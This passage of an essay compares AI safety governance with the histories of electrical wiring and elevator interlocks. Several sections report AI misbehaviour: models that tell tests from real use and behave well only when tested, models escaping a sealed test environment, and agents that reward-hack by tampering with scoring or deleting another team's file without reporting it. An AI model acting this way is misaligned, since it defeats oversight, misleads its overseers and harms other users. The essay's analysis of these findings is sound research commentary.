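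In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has that effect. Below 0.375, the developer does better by carrying on as before. Laufer and colleagues proved that there is always a range of rules that backfires unless one company takes all the revenue. Their simulations suggest that the range is wider when the developer takes a larger share. They also found the effect when companies could invest in a product's performance as well as its safety. In one example with three specialists, a rule that applied only to specialists made two of the three products less safe.

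In the table, a rule for the developer alone raises safety, but by less than rules for both companies. With both rules, each company also earns more than it would without regulation. The companies could agree to do the extra work without rules, but the specialist acts last and, with nothing to enforce the agreement, would profit by breaking its promise once the developer had done its part.

### How defenders of sector regulation can reply

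The most direct reply is to set strict standards. Laufer and colleagues proved that a rule for specialists can't backfire if it requires at least as much safety as the companies would have provided without it. In the table, a minimum of 0.60 raises the product's safety. Regulators in some industries already have demanding safety standards to apply, and in aviation, for example, AI has had to meet them.

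This reply has two weaknesses. First, a regulator can't easily know how safe companies would have made a new kind of product on their own, so it can't be sure that its standard is high enough. Second, a strict rule can still shift most of the cost onto the specialist. At 0.60, the developer's profit rises to 0.30 while the specialist's falls to zero. In practice, small companies might stop making medical products and leave the market to firms that can bargain for better terms.

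Contracts could also discourage the developer from cutting its safety work. In the model, the companies agree only on how to divide the revenue, so the developer can make such cuts without breaking any agreement. A real specialist could refuse to pay unless the developer passed certain tests, and a hospital could demand the test results from the specialist. A sector rule would then affect the developer through its customers. This should work better for a large hospital software company than for a small clinic, which has little influence over a major AI developer.

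Defenders can also question whether one company's safety work can replace another's. In the model, safety is a single quantity, so the specialist can make up for anything the developer leaves out. Real hazards often don't allow this. A developer can't set a hospital's maximum dose of insulin, which supports the case for sector rules. But if an AI model misreads doctors' abbreviations, the hospital can't retrain it, and a strict sector rule may force the hospital to stop using the product.

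I find sector regulation most convincing when it comes with some duties for developers. A health regulator can test whether a product recommends dangerous doses, but the results may no longer apply once the developer changes the model. At a minimum, the developer would have to tell its customers beforehand so that they could repeat the tests.

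## The view that AI differs too much for the precedents to guide us

Some critics doubt that electricity and elevators can teach us much about AI, but for opposite reasons. One group thinks AI is more dangerous than electricity was, because nobody fully understands how a model will behave and a future model might work against the people running it. The other thinks a firm depends less on its AI model than a building does on its power supply, because the model is far easier to replace.

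### Why a model is harder to make safe than a wire

Electrical safety rests on simple arithmetic. An American wall outlet supplies about 120 volts, so a 1,500-watt heater draws 12.5 amps. Two such heaters on one circuit draw 25 amps, which is too much for 15-amp wiring. An electrician can work this out before anybody plugs in a heater. If somebody overloads the circuit anyway, the current melts a metal strip in the fuse and the heaters go off.

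Nobody can do that arithmetic for a language model, because its behavior comes from training, not from rules an engineer wrote. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* contrasts older sciences, where reliable technology usually followed theory, with AI, which has advanced largely through "alchemical" experimentation. The contrast is slightly overstated, since steam engines drove factories for decades before physicists had a good theory of heat. But an engineer could take a steam engine apart and see what each piece did. Trott's *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* makes a similar point about toaster ovens. Most people can't explain how one works, but they assume somebody can, whereas even the people who build language models can only partly explain them.

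Testing makes up for some of this ignorance, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, warns that pre-release tests don't reliably predict a model's risks. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a model, unlike a fuse, may behave well only during tests.

A model's behavior can also change after a customer has started relying on it. In *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (Prospect, 2025), Ethan Zuckerman accepts much of the comparison with electricity but objects to calling AI "normal" because the word suggests that people understand how it behaves. His example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. For about a day in May 2025, Grok brought up debunked claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to questions about other subjects, including the weather. The probable cause was a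 change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company sends to the model with every question. A power company can also send out a bad supply, but a voltmeter will detect it, while no comparable meter exists for false claims.

AI suppliers also sell a different kind of product from the one utilities sold. A utility sold electricity, and the factory's own machines and workers determined what was made with it. When a firm builds on an AI model, the supplier's product does some of the reasoning, which Kshirsagar calls "renting cognition" in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Kshirsagar is mainly concerned with who will profit, but the difference also matters for safety. Bad current might burn out a hospital's equipment, but a bad model might recommend the wrong dose even when the equipment is working perfectly.

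### Systems that could work around their safeguards

Unlike the electric current that a fuse interrupts, future AI systems may have aims and try to get around their safeguards. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) classes AI with steam and electricity as a technology that almost every industry can use, but argues that AI also replaces thinking, acts without human intervention and could speed up its own development.

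That last possibility is central to AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly enough for society to adapt. In 2025, the group expected AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and thought the resulting systems would be far too capable for ordinary safeguards.

Their explanation starts from computer security, where a company can assume that its spam filter isn't plotting against it, that most attackers won't spend a government's budget on one victim, and that hackers can't overthrow the legal system that forbids hacking. A highly capable AI system with hostile aims would break all three assumptions. The group therefore compares the problem to espionage, where an agency needs good passwords but also has to worry that one of its own employees is a spy. They think monitoring could help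 while AI remains near human ability, but beyond that point people would need to make sure that the system had no wish to harm them.

People disagree about how close AI is to this point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, concluded that existing systems couldn't yet escape everyone's control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, according to *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026). The escape wasn't a lasting loss of control, but it has no parallel in the history of wiring.

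Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a more cautious version of the argument in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They point out that airplanes crash and industrial machinery breaks down, so AI isn't exceptional merely because it can fail. They worry that the same system may work in many fields, use outside tools, carry out long series of actions and operate very widely, all at once. They also insist that each step from a local failure to a catastrophe needs its own evidence.

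This version is more useful for judging the precedents because the features vary between products. A program that drafts messages for a nurse to check is fairly similar to a machine on a power line. An AI agent that has the hospital's passwords and works overnight without supervision is much less similar, even if it uses the same model as the drafting program.

### How easily a firm can change models

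Critics on the other side first argue that AI users have more suppliers to choose from. Most buildings have one connection to the power grid, and their owners can't switch to another grid when theirs fails. A firm that loses access to one AI model can often buy access to another, or run an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) on its own computers.

This option is valuable only if the substitutes are good enough. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they trail the best models available to the public. For each open-weight model, he took the day its weights came out and looked back to the first day a proprietary model had achieved the same score on an index of AI performance. The lags were mostly a few months:

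| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The lag between open-weight and proprietary models grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3, when it was still the best open-weight model. It scored 337, against 368 for the leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2. A firm that had to switch from the leading proprietary model to Kimi K3.1 Pro that day would have gone back about three months.

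Other estimates are somewhat longer. The research organization Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not.

Even a ten-month lag may not matter much to a hospital that only needs its software to draft messages as well as it did last year. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that both open and proprietary models can handle tasks of less than eight hours, but that proprietary models reach longer tasks about four months earlier. Mozilla advocates open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's. The lag matters more to firms that need the best model available. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models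 as in "perpetual catch-up" because proprietary ones keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

Similar scores don't make two models interchangeable, however. A hospital's diesel generator produces the same kind of current as the power station, so the lights and pumps work as before. A replacement model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the hospital would have to retest its software before using it to care for patients. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), switching is also difficult because organizations redesign their procedures around an AI system and their staff become skilled at working with that particular system. To be ready for an emergency, a firm would need to choose and test a substitute in advance.

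American factories mostly generated their own electricity before they turned to utilities, which also weakens the contrast with AI. Today's choice of AI suppliers could likewise narrow as the industry matures. Kshirsagar expects that only a few very rich companies will be able to keep replacing AI chips, which he thinks last one to three years, and he sees open-weight models as the main counterweight to that concentration.

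Open-weight models also make the safety problem harder. Nobody can recall the weights after their release, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. The supplier can't withdraw a downloaded model, which protects a bank that relies on it but also lets criminals keep using it if it turns out to be dangerous.

### What an argument from analogy can prove

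The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument by analogy. Two things are alike in certain known ways, and one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in this way that other planets might support life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

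The similarities Reid noted were real, but they did little to show that a planet could support life. The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished horizontal relations, the resemblances between two cases, from vertical relations, which connect the features within each case. Even many resemblances prove little unless the shared features help explain the feature being inferred. Differences likewise count against the conclusion when they bear on that feature.

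English law provides an example. In 1932 the House of Lords held that a ginger beer maker owed a duty of care to a customer who had fallen ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. In 1941 a court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repairs had caused an elevator to collapse. The two products had almost nothing in common, but in both cases the victim had no chance to inspect the product first. The principle did not help a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine it and knew about its defects.

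The same test can be applied to a common claim: electricity became safe, so AI will too. Both serve many industries, and both alarmed the public early on, but neither fact made electricity safer. The table lists some features that did:

| What helped make electricity safer | Whether AI has it |
|---|---|
| Engineers can calculate a safe load | No. Developers rely on tests, which miss some risks |
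| A fuse cuts off a dangerous current automatically | Partly. Filters can block some outputs, but no single measurement shows when a model is dangerous |
| Wiring stays much as it was when an inspector approved it | Often not. A supplier can change the model or its instructions |
| Fires and shocks are easy to notice | Sometimes. A car crash is obvious, but an unfair rejection by a hiring program may not be |
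| Customers want safer products | Yes, at least where they can tell which products are safer |

The claim is much too strong for this evidence. The comparison suggests only that AI could become safer if people find other ways to do what calculation, fuses and stable equipment did for electricity. Even if AI matched electricity perfectly, that would be limited comfort, because electricity killed many people during the several decades it took to become safer, and it still kills some today.

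### The technologies that history leaves out

Electricity and the elevator are also unusually encouraging examples. People study them partly because they are still widely used, which is partly because engineers managed to control their dangers.

Asbestos also spread through many unrelated industries. Builders, shipyards, carmakers and textile mills used it because it resists heat. But its fibers cause cancer, and many countries eventually banned it because they couldn't make its general use acceptably safe. Suppose people had made 12 of 20 equally widespread technologies safe and abandoned the other eight. Somebody who looked only at those still in use would miss cases like asbestos and find a success rate of 100 percent, when the true rate was 60 percent.

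The essay *ai is not normal technology* describes a related mistake, which is to dismiss a predicted radical break with the past because many earlier predictions of one were wrong. By that reasoning, nothing could ever cause a larger change than people had already seen. The essay also questions whether AI belongs in the same category as electricity, since earlier inventions helped people think and act, while AI can do some of the thinking itself.

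People who expect disaster can choose their examples too. The AI Futures Project compares AI skeptics to people who doubted in early March 2020 that the new coronavirus would become a very serious pandemic. The group acknowledges that it could have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, but argues that uncertainty doesn't justify acting as if the risk were zero. That is a good argument for taking precautions, but it doesn't help us estimate how likely the danger is.

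Histories can also make a complicated change look simple, because simple stories are easier to repeat. One example is the disputed story that a strike ended the elevator operator's job.

### How comparisons with nuclear weapons have gone wrong

Researchers have compared AI to nuclear technology often enough to show where such comparisons tend to fail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history. One popular proposal is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material and inspects facilities.

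Most of the analyses Hatz reviewed found serious problems with the idea. Inspectors can track uranium more easily than software, so inspections may not work for AI even if both technologies are powerful and dangerous. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work, and AI changes faster than international bodies usually do. No event has produced the kind of agreement about AI's dangers that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

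The nuclear comparison better supports a narrower proposal from some researchers, which is to control the supply of advanced computer chips roughly as governments control uranium. Like uranium, chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. But chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. And once somebody releases a model's weights, other people can use them without repeating the training, a problem with no direct nuclear parallel.

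The choice of period also matters. Earlier works in the review often looked to the 1940s, when scientists first tried to prevent or control the atomic bomb, while many recent ones look to later treaties and safety rules. Hatz suggests that AI may be changing so fast that the most relevant comparison shifts before researchers finish studying it.

Hatz still defends the nuclear comparison, because it can be useful without a close match. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The episode suggests that a country will resist an agreement that locks in a rival's lead, and this could be true of AI even though software is very different from uranium. Hatz adds that we can also learn from working out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

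This defense is reasonable, but it is easy to conclude too much from it. If a comparison is instructive whether or not it fits, its being instructive is no evidence that AI will turn out the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes using an analogy as a source of ideas from using it as a reason to believe a conclusion, and a precedent that is excellent for the first use can be poor for the second.

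### Learning how hazards spread without predicting the outcome

The best reply to the critics is that a precedent can show how a hazard spreads without predicting the outcome. Gentner (2025) writes in *Analogy* that two situations are analogous when the same relations hold among their parts, even if the parts are nothing alike. A brake and a language model have little in common, but a design flaw in either reaches every buyer because each buyer gets a copy of the same design. That is true even though engineers understand the brake much better.

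The precedent of supply failures applies less fully to AI. An outage stops many businesses at once only if they have no substitute ready, so Raschka's figures give a reason to expect less disruption from AI outages than from blackouts, at least among firms that have prepared. Estimating how often AI will fail, or how long people will take to make it safer, requires evidence about AI itself.

Electricity and elevators are least useful as precedents for AI systems that might work around their own safeguards, because neither technology tries to do so. The AI Futures Project uses an analogy with espionage instead, which needs the same scrutiny. A spy already has a motive for betraying an employer, but researchers still disagree about whether AI systems will develop comparable aims.

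## Do accidents begin in the shared technology or in how each user runs it?

If accidents come mainly from the shared technology, hotels, factories and offices should all have similar ones, and changing the technology should prevent many of them. If they come mainly from how the technology is used, they should happen mostly to owners who install it badly or neglect it. The early records of electricity and elevators partly support both explanations, as do recent tests of AI models.

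### The first electrical fires

Textile mills were early buyers of electric light, but the arc lamps then on sale were a fire hazard there. In an arc lamp, current jumps across a gap between two carbon rods and makes their tips white-hot. Burning bits of carbon could fall from an open lamp onto a cotton mill's lint and yarn. Histories of electrical safety often repeat that one insurer had counted 23 fires in 65 New England mills by 1881. The figure is hard to trace to the insurer's own records. Even if it is right, it could include small fires and several at the same mill.

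Better evidence of the causes comes from the rules that the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers, adopted on October 19, 1881. Lynett (1950), in *NEC - History and Purpose*, reprints all seven. They give almost no reasons, but it is fairly easy to infer which faults the insurers had in mind:

| What the insurers required | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Wires that conduct 50% better than the lamps need | Thin wires overheating |
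| Two coats of insulation, and 8 inches between wires and any metal | Current leaking into pipes, beams or other wires |
| Glass globes closed at the bottom, with spark arrestors in mills and shop windows | Burning carbon falling on goods |
| A shutoff where outside current enters a building | Wires staying live when nobody needs the lights |

The first rule would have cut the heat in a barely adequate wire by a third, because heat at a given current is proportional to resistance, and a wire that conducts one and a half times as well has two thirds of the resistance.

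Most of these precautions concern installation. Applicants had to send the insurers a three-foot sample of the wire they planned to use. A current that was safe in a thick, well-insulated wire could start a fire in a thin one, which fits the view that hazards arise where people use a technology.

The open arc lamp, by contrast, dropped sparks wherever it hung. Every buyer therefore received the same flaw, but a spark that was harmless on a paved street could burn down a mill. The insurers evidently saw no need to choose between fixing the lamp and making rules for the building, since they prohibited open lamps altogether and also required spark arrestors wherever there were flammable goods.

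### How lighting current killed people on telegraph wires

An electrical fire usually damaged the building whose owner had bought the lamps. But in the streets of New York, one company's current could kill another company's workers.

By the late 1880s, telegraph, telephone and lighting wires ran close together above the streets, often on the same poles. Telegraph wires were normally harmless to touch, but a long circuit of arc lamps could need several thousand volts. If a lighting wire lost its insulation and touched a telegraph wire, the lighting current could travel along the telegraph wire and kill someone several streets away. In April 1888 a boy died after touching a broken telegraph wire on East Broadway. In October 1889 John Feeks, a lineman for the telegraph company Western Union, took hold of a wire in lower Manhattan that should have been harmless, and died at once. Nobody established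 whose current had killed him.

Thomas Edison used the deaths against his competitors. His company sold low-voltage direct current through underground wires, while his main rival, George Westinghouse, sold alternating current, which traveled through the streets at high voltage. In 1888 Edison let Harold Brown, an engineer campaigning against alternating current, use his laboratory for experiments that killed dogs with it. After Feeks died, Edison argued in the *North American Review* that burying high-voltage wires would only move the deaths to manholes, houses and offices. He wanted to prohibit alternating currents, which he called "as unnecessary as they are dangerous." Gas companies also had reason to encourage the panic, although gas lighting caused more fires and deaths than electric lighting.

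Edison was right that a lower voltage makes contact less dangerous. But many arc lamps ran on high-voltage direct current, so a ban on alternating current would have left deadly wires overhead.

The city concentrated on the wires. State law already required companies to bury them, but the companies were slow to obey, and when the mayor ordered dangerous wires cut down, they persuaded a court to stop the work. In December 1889 the city won the right to continue, and crews pulled down wires and poles. Much of New York went back to gas lamps and candles for the New Year. The companies later moved their wires underground, which kept them away from telegraph linemen whether they carried alternating or direct current. Alternating current later became the usual supply.

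This history weakens the case for leaving each industry to control its own use of a technology. Western Union couldn't protect Feeks from a lighting company's bad insulation, however carefully it maintained its own wires. Poor workmanship at particular companies caused the hazard, but someone with authority over all of them had to deal with it.

### What the deaths on elevators had in common

The record for elevators is fuller. *Results of a Survey of Elevator Interlocks* (Oakes and Dickinson, 1921) combined an inspection of thousands of landings with a count of accidents. The two engineers worked at the Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory that was helping to write a national elevator code. The code's writers disagreed most about how to protect the landing doors.

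For a national count of deaths, the engineers collected newspaper reports from January 1913 to July 1918:

| Type of accident | Deaths | Fell into the shaft | Crushed at the landing | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 407 | 36.9% | 36.9% | 26.2% |
| Semipublic | 36 | 41.7% | 27.8% | 30.5% |
| Industrial | 528 | 37.4% | 13.0% | 49.6% |
| Unclassified | 7 | | | |

Public accidents were those in hotels, apartment houses and offices, plus accidents to customers in department stores. Accidents to the stores' employees counted as industrial. Semipublic accidents were those in places such as hospitals and garages.

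An interlock could have prevented most of the deaths in the middle two columns. At the time an operator drove the car with a lever, and one popular interlock worked as follows:

1. The operator stops the car at a landing and puts the lever in its neutral position, and the interlock releases the landing door.
2. As the door opens, a slotted metal flap drops and catches the lever, so the car can't move while someone is in the doorway.
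3. When the operator closes and locks the door, the flap frees the lever.
4. The door stays locked after the car leaves, so nobody on the landing can open it onto an empty shaft.

The second step prevents people from being crushed between the car and the doorframe, and the fourth prevents falls. Other interlocks used an electric circuit instead of a flap to hold the car. A cheaper device, the door contact, stopped the car from moving while the door was open but didn't lock the door, so an ordinary latch had to keep people out of the shaft. The engineers examined several hundred latches and found that 30 percent were out of order. Some were so badly designed that if someone closed the door quickly, it would bounce open before the latch caught.

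Oakes and Dickinson attributed 73.8 percent of public deaths to the lack of an interlock with a strong lock. For industrial deaths, they averaged the figures from the newspaper reports and state records and got 54 percent. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 73.8 percent as the figure for all fatal accidents. The newspaper reports alone imply about 61 percent for public and industrial deaths combined.

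These figures are strong evidence that the accidents began in the shared technology. Hotel guests and factory workers had little in common, but falls into the shaft caused almost the same share of deaths in both groups, and the same device could have prevented those falls.

The evidence is weaker for the rest of the industrial deaths, about half of which did not involve landing doors. Lee Gray explains in *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920* (Elevator World, 2019) that passenger elevators gained enclosed cars, doors and trained operators, while freight elevators remained open platforms. Workers jumped on and off the moving platforms, and badly stacked freight could push a rider off. A factory that fitted interlocks would still have needed rules about loading and riding.

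### Whose carelessness?

Gray went through more than 1,000 descriptions of accidents, mostly in factories and warehouses, from factory inspectors, police and a coroner. Very few involved a mechanical failure, which was usually a broken hoisting rope. The coroner's records for Cook County, which includes Chicago, also show that few deaths came from falling elevators, the danger that people had feared most and that Otis's brake had addressed. Falls killed 24 of the 401 people who died in elevator accidents there between 1904 and 1916, or 6 percent.

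Most of the remaining accidents count as human error, and the reports often cited "carelessness". Blaming the user could be misleading, as the death of Frank Parkhurst in Chicago's Reliance Building in 1906 shows. The coroner said Parkhurst had tried to board the elevator before the gates closed. According to a newspaper, he was waiting on the seventh floor, saw the automatic doors half open and stepped forward, but the car was at the sixth floor. He fell ten feet onto its roof and was crushed against the wall. Gray infers that the doors had failed to close after the car's last stop there. A properly locked door would have made Parkhurst's mistake harmless.

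Safety equipment could also create new ways to make a mistake. Many freight shafts had gates that covered only the lower half of the opening, so workers leaned over them to look for the car. In 1888 Frank Sessions looked down a shaft at a casket factory in Worcester, Massachusetts, and the descending platform caught his neck against the gate. He survived because his head slipped through a gap in the frame, and the police concluded in their report that the elevator was "amply guarded."

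The easiest way to prevent an accident may therefore not be to prevent the last mistake before it. Parkhurst made the last mistake himself, but locking one door would have been much easier than making every office worker in Chicago pay attention.

### Busy buildings that nobody maintained

An interlock only helps if it works, and that varied widely between users. Oakes and Dickinson divided buildings into three groups. Large offices, first-class hotels and big department stores had heavy traffic and regular maintenance. Smaller hotels, workshops and stores often had heavy traffic but no regular maintenance, and this group contained most of the elevators in almost any city. Warehouses and very small shops had light traffic, and their elevators got little attention.

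The table shows how many of the installed safety devices were out of order:

| Place | Busy, well maintained | Busy, no regular maintenance | Lightly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 2.2% | 15.1% | 2.3% |
| Pennsylvania outside Philadelphia | 6.7% | 11.5% | 2.0% |
| Philadelphia | 2.2% | 58% | None inspected |

Part of the difference in New Jersey may come from the equipment. Three quarters of the electromechanical interlocks there, about 500, were in a single group of very well-maintained buildings, and none had failed. Without that group, the failure rate in well-maintained buildings would rise to about 5.5 percent, still much lower than 15.1 percent.

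The high rate for Philadelphia comes from only 99 landings, 57 of which had broken interlocks. More than half of the failures were in one group of buildings that the city's inspector had evidently overlooked. Oakes and Dickinson left those failures out and reported 28 percent, but they seem to have kept the landings where they occurred in the total. Leaving out those landings as well gives at least 40 percent.

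Some elevator interlocks gave no protection because someone had switched them off. An elevator needs an emergency switch that overrides the interlocks, so that the operator can still move the car during a fire or after a door circuit fails. In a sample of 504 landings in uptown New York, the interlocks worked at only 44.6 percent. A breakdown had disabled them at 26.0 percent, and at the other 29.4 percent the equipment was sound but the emergency switch was on. In a separate group of 22 cars with a similar device on the car gate, someone had tied up or plugged seven of the devices.

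The design of the release switches made operators likely to abuse them. An operator could press the button once and leave it on for weeks or months, and most switches had no glass cover. Oakes and Dickinson recommended a release that worked only while the operator held it down. Under their proposal, the same operators in the same poorly maintained buildings could still move a stalled car, but they could no longer leave the doors unprotected all day by pressing a button once.

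The engineers also criticized manufacturers who sold flimsy interlocks at low prices. These often broke soon and cost more in the end than good ones. Many interlocks in Philadelphia had worked well for 15 years or longer, with repairs costing no more than a dollar per landing over the whole period. A building owner who bought a bad interlock had made a poor choice but had not designed it.

### What changed where the law required interlocks

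The survey covered places with very different laws, so it also shows what owners did when nobody forced them to protect the doors. In the table, a safety device means either an interlock or a door contact:

| Place | Interlocks required? | Landings with a safety device | Landings with a working device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | Yes | 100% | 87% |
| Rest of Pennsylvania | Yes | 100% | 91% |
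| New Jersey | Yes | 85% | 80% |
| Downtown New York | No | 36% | 36% |
| Uptown New York | No | 8% | 6% |

In downtown New York, careful owners of the large office buildings along Broadway had fitted devices at 1,926 landings without any law requiring it, and only two of the devices were out of order. But almost two thirds of the landings there still had no device, and a few streets of workshops and smaller buildings uptown had almost none.

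A law didn't guarantee compliance either. New Jersey required interlocks, but 559 of the 1,466 landings inspected there had no protection or only a device that fell short of the law, usually a door contact. Some of these contacts were older than the law. In many parts of one state, building owners didn't seem to know about the requirement, and many installed interlocks only after an insurance inspector wrote to them.

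Oakes and Dickinson were most impressed by Philadelphia, which required interlocks on passenger elevators and enforced the rule. Four people died on the city's passenger elevators in 1918, and three were operators or mechanics. No passenger or operator died on an electric passenger elevator that year. Freight elevators, which weren't required to have interlocks, killed 19 people.

That contrast probably overstates what the interlocks achieved. Freight elevators were more dangerous for other reasons too, and the figures don't show how many elevators of each kind the city had or how many people had died before the law. Still, Philadelphia's record fits the rest of the evidence. A common rule put the device in every building the engineers inspected, including those whose owners would not have bought it themselves. Whether it kept working then depended on each building's staff.

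### How far to trust the newspaper count

No national agency counted elevator accidents in this period, as Gray points out in Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920 Statistics*. Oakes and Dickinson therefore relied on clipping bureaus, which searched newspapers for articles on subjects their clients requested. One in New York advertised access to more than 3,000 newspapers and 1,000 magazines. Gray considers this method thorough but unscientific.

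The clippings certainly missed many deaths. They included about 95 industrial deaths a year for the whole country, but the official records in the same survey imply about 115 a year in just four states:

| State | Industrial deaths on elevators | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 50 | 1918 | 50 |
| New York | 47 | 13 months, 1914–15 | 43 |
| Massachusetts | 67 | Four years, 1913–17 | 17 |
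| Wisconsin | 14 | Three years, 1915–17 | 5 |

Newspapers missed injuries even more often than deaths, and they rarely reported one like a crushed foot in a warehouse. The clippings contain 1.4 injuries for every death, while the Massachusetts records contain 39.

The shares of deaths by cause are more reliable than the totals, because official records show a similar pattern. Coroners attributed 87 percent of 721 elevator deaths in Manhattan, and 80 percent of those in Cook County, to falling down the shaft or being crushed by the car. In the industrial records of the four states, accidents at the landing door caused between 49 and 72 percent of deaths.

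Neither kind of record shows which buildings were the most dangerous. To compare the risks, the engineers would have needed to know how many elevators each kind of building had and how many people rode them. The 528 industrial deaths would represent a lower risk per elevator if factories had twice as many elevators as hotels and offices than if they had half as many.

### AI agents that cheat

Recent tests of AI agents let us ask the same question about AI. An agent is an AI model that carries out a series of actions with software tools. Some agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or by reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that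 another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat in the same 25 scenarios. The table shows some of the results, with the last figure coming from Faisal:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
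| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Every model faced the same scenarios, so the differences seem to come from the models, which supports the view that accidents begin in the shared technology. A bank and a hospital that built agents on the last model in the table would both start with a much higher risk of their agents cheating than if they had chosen the first, however well they understood their own businesses. The three Google models differ greatly from one another, so a buyer can't judge the risk from the developer's name.

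A test that changes only the model can't show how much its surroundings matter. Similarly, testing several brands of elevator door interlock in one well-maintained building would reveal the bad brands, but not what happens when nobody oils the interlocks.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how agents' surroundings affect whether they cheat. The 17 experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents, who worked in groups and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, though such agents rarely cheated when working alone.

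Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labeled it as rejected. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent also cheated again when given a new problem and an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

These results favor the view that hazards depend on use, since the firm that sets up a group of agents decides how much of the others' work each agent can see. The firm can keep rejected work out of the shared record, which no developer can do for it. Instructions matter too. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found that stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks but did not end it.

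The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Gray Swan and Vaid used different tasks, so comparing their percentages cannot show whether the model or the setting matters more. Vaid's results may also reveal a shared defect. If models from several developers all tend to copy a cheat they have seen, a firm can limit the damage by separating its agents, but the tendency itself comes with the models. Similarly, careful operators could leave the elevator's emergency switch alone, but only a better design would protect buildings with careless operators.

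### Chatbots that gave voters wrong answers

It can be hard to agree on what a test of AI has measured. Before the American elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of how seven AI services answered voters' questions. Its founder reports the results in Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong about a stated fact, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline.

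The error rate depended heavily on the service. On voting questions, one in three answers from Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. Gardner concludes that the choice of service matters more than the choice of question. At first sight, this seems to support the view that accidents begin in the shared technology, because voters who asked the same questions got better or worse answers depending on the product.

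But the company that runs a chatbot adds instructions, safeguards for sensitive subjects and usually a web search to the model. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes safeguards that include directing people to accurate voting information. Software companies can instead build their own products on a model through a developer interface, which may leave out some of these additions.

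A service's wrong answers may therefore come from its web search or its instructions rather than from the model. If so, the results favor the view that hazards depend on use, because each company decides what to add to the model. To separate these causes, researchers would need to ask the same model the same questions on the same days, with and without each addition.

In 2024, Meta objected to a test in which experts judged half of the answers about elections from several AI models to be inaccurate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024). Meta's Llama 2 had described a nonexistent service that let Californians vote by text message. The testers had used developer interfaces, and the article acknowledged that these don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. A Meta spokesperson said that Llama 2 was a model for developers and not something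 the public would ask about elections. That seems to make the companies that build on the model responsible for accuracy, but the public could already use Llama 2 through chatbots on Perplexity Labs and Poe.

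## What stops when the shared supply stops?

A hotel owner in the 1920s could buy good interlocks, oil them and train the operators, but the elevators would still stop if the power station did. Using a technology carefully does little to protect against a supply failure unless it includes arranging a backup supply beforehand. Blackouts provide the best evidence of what happens when a shared supply fails, because they stop almost every kind of business in a region at once.

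### Three large blackouts

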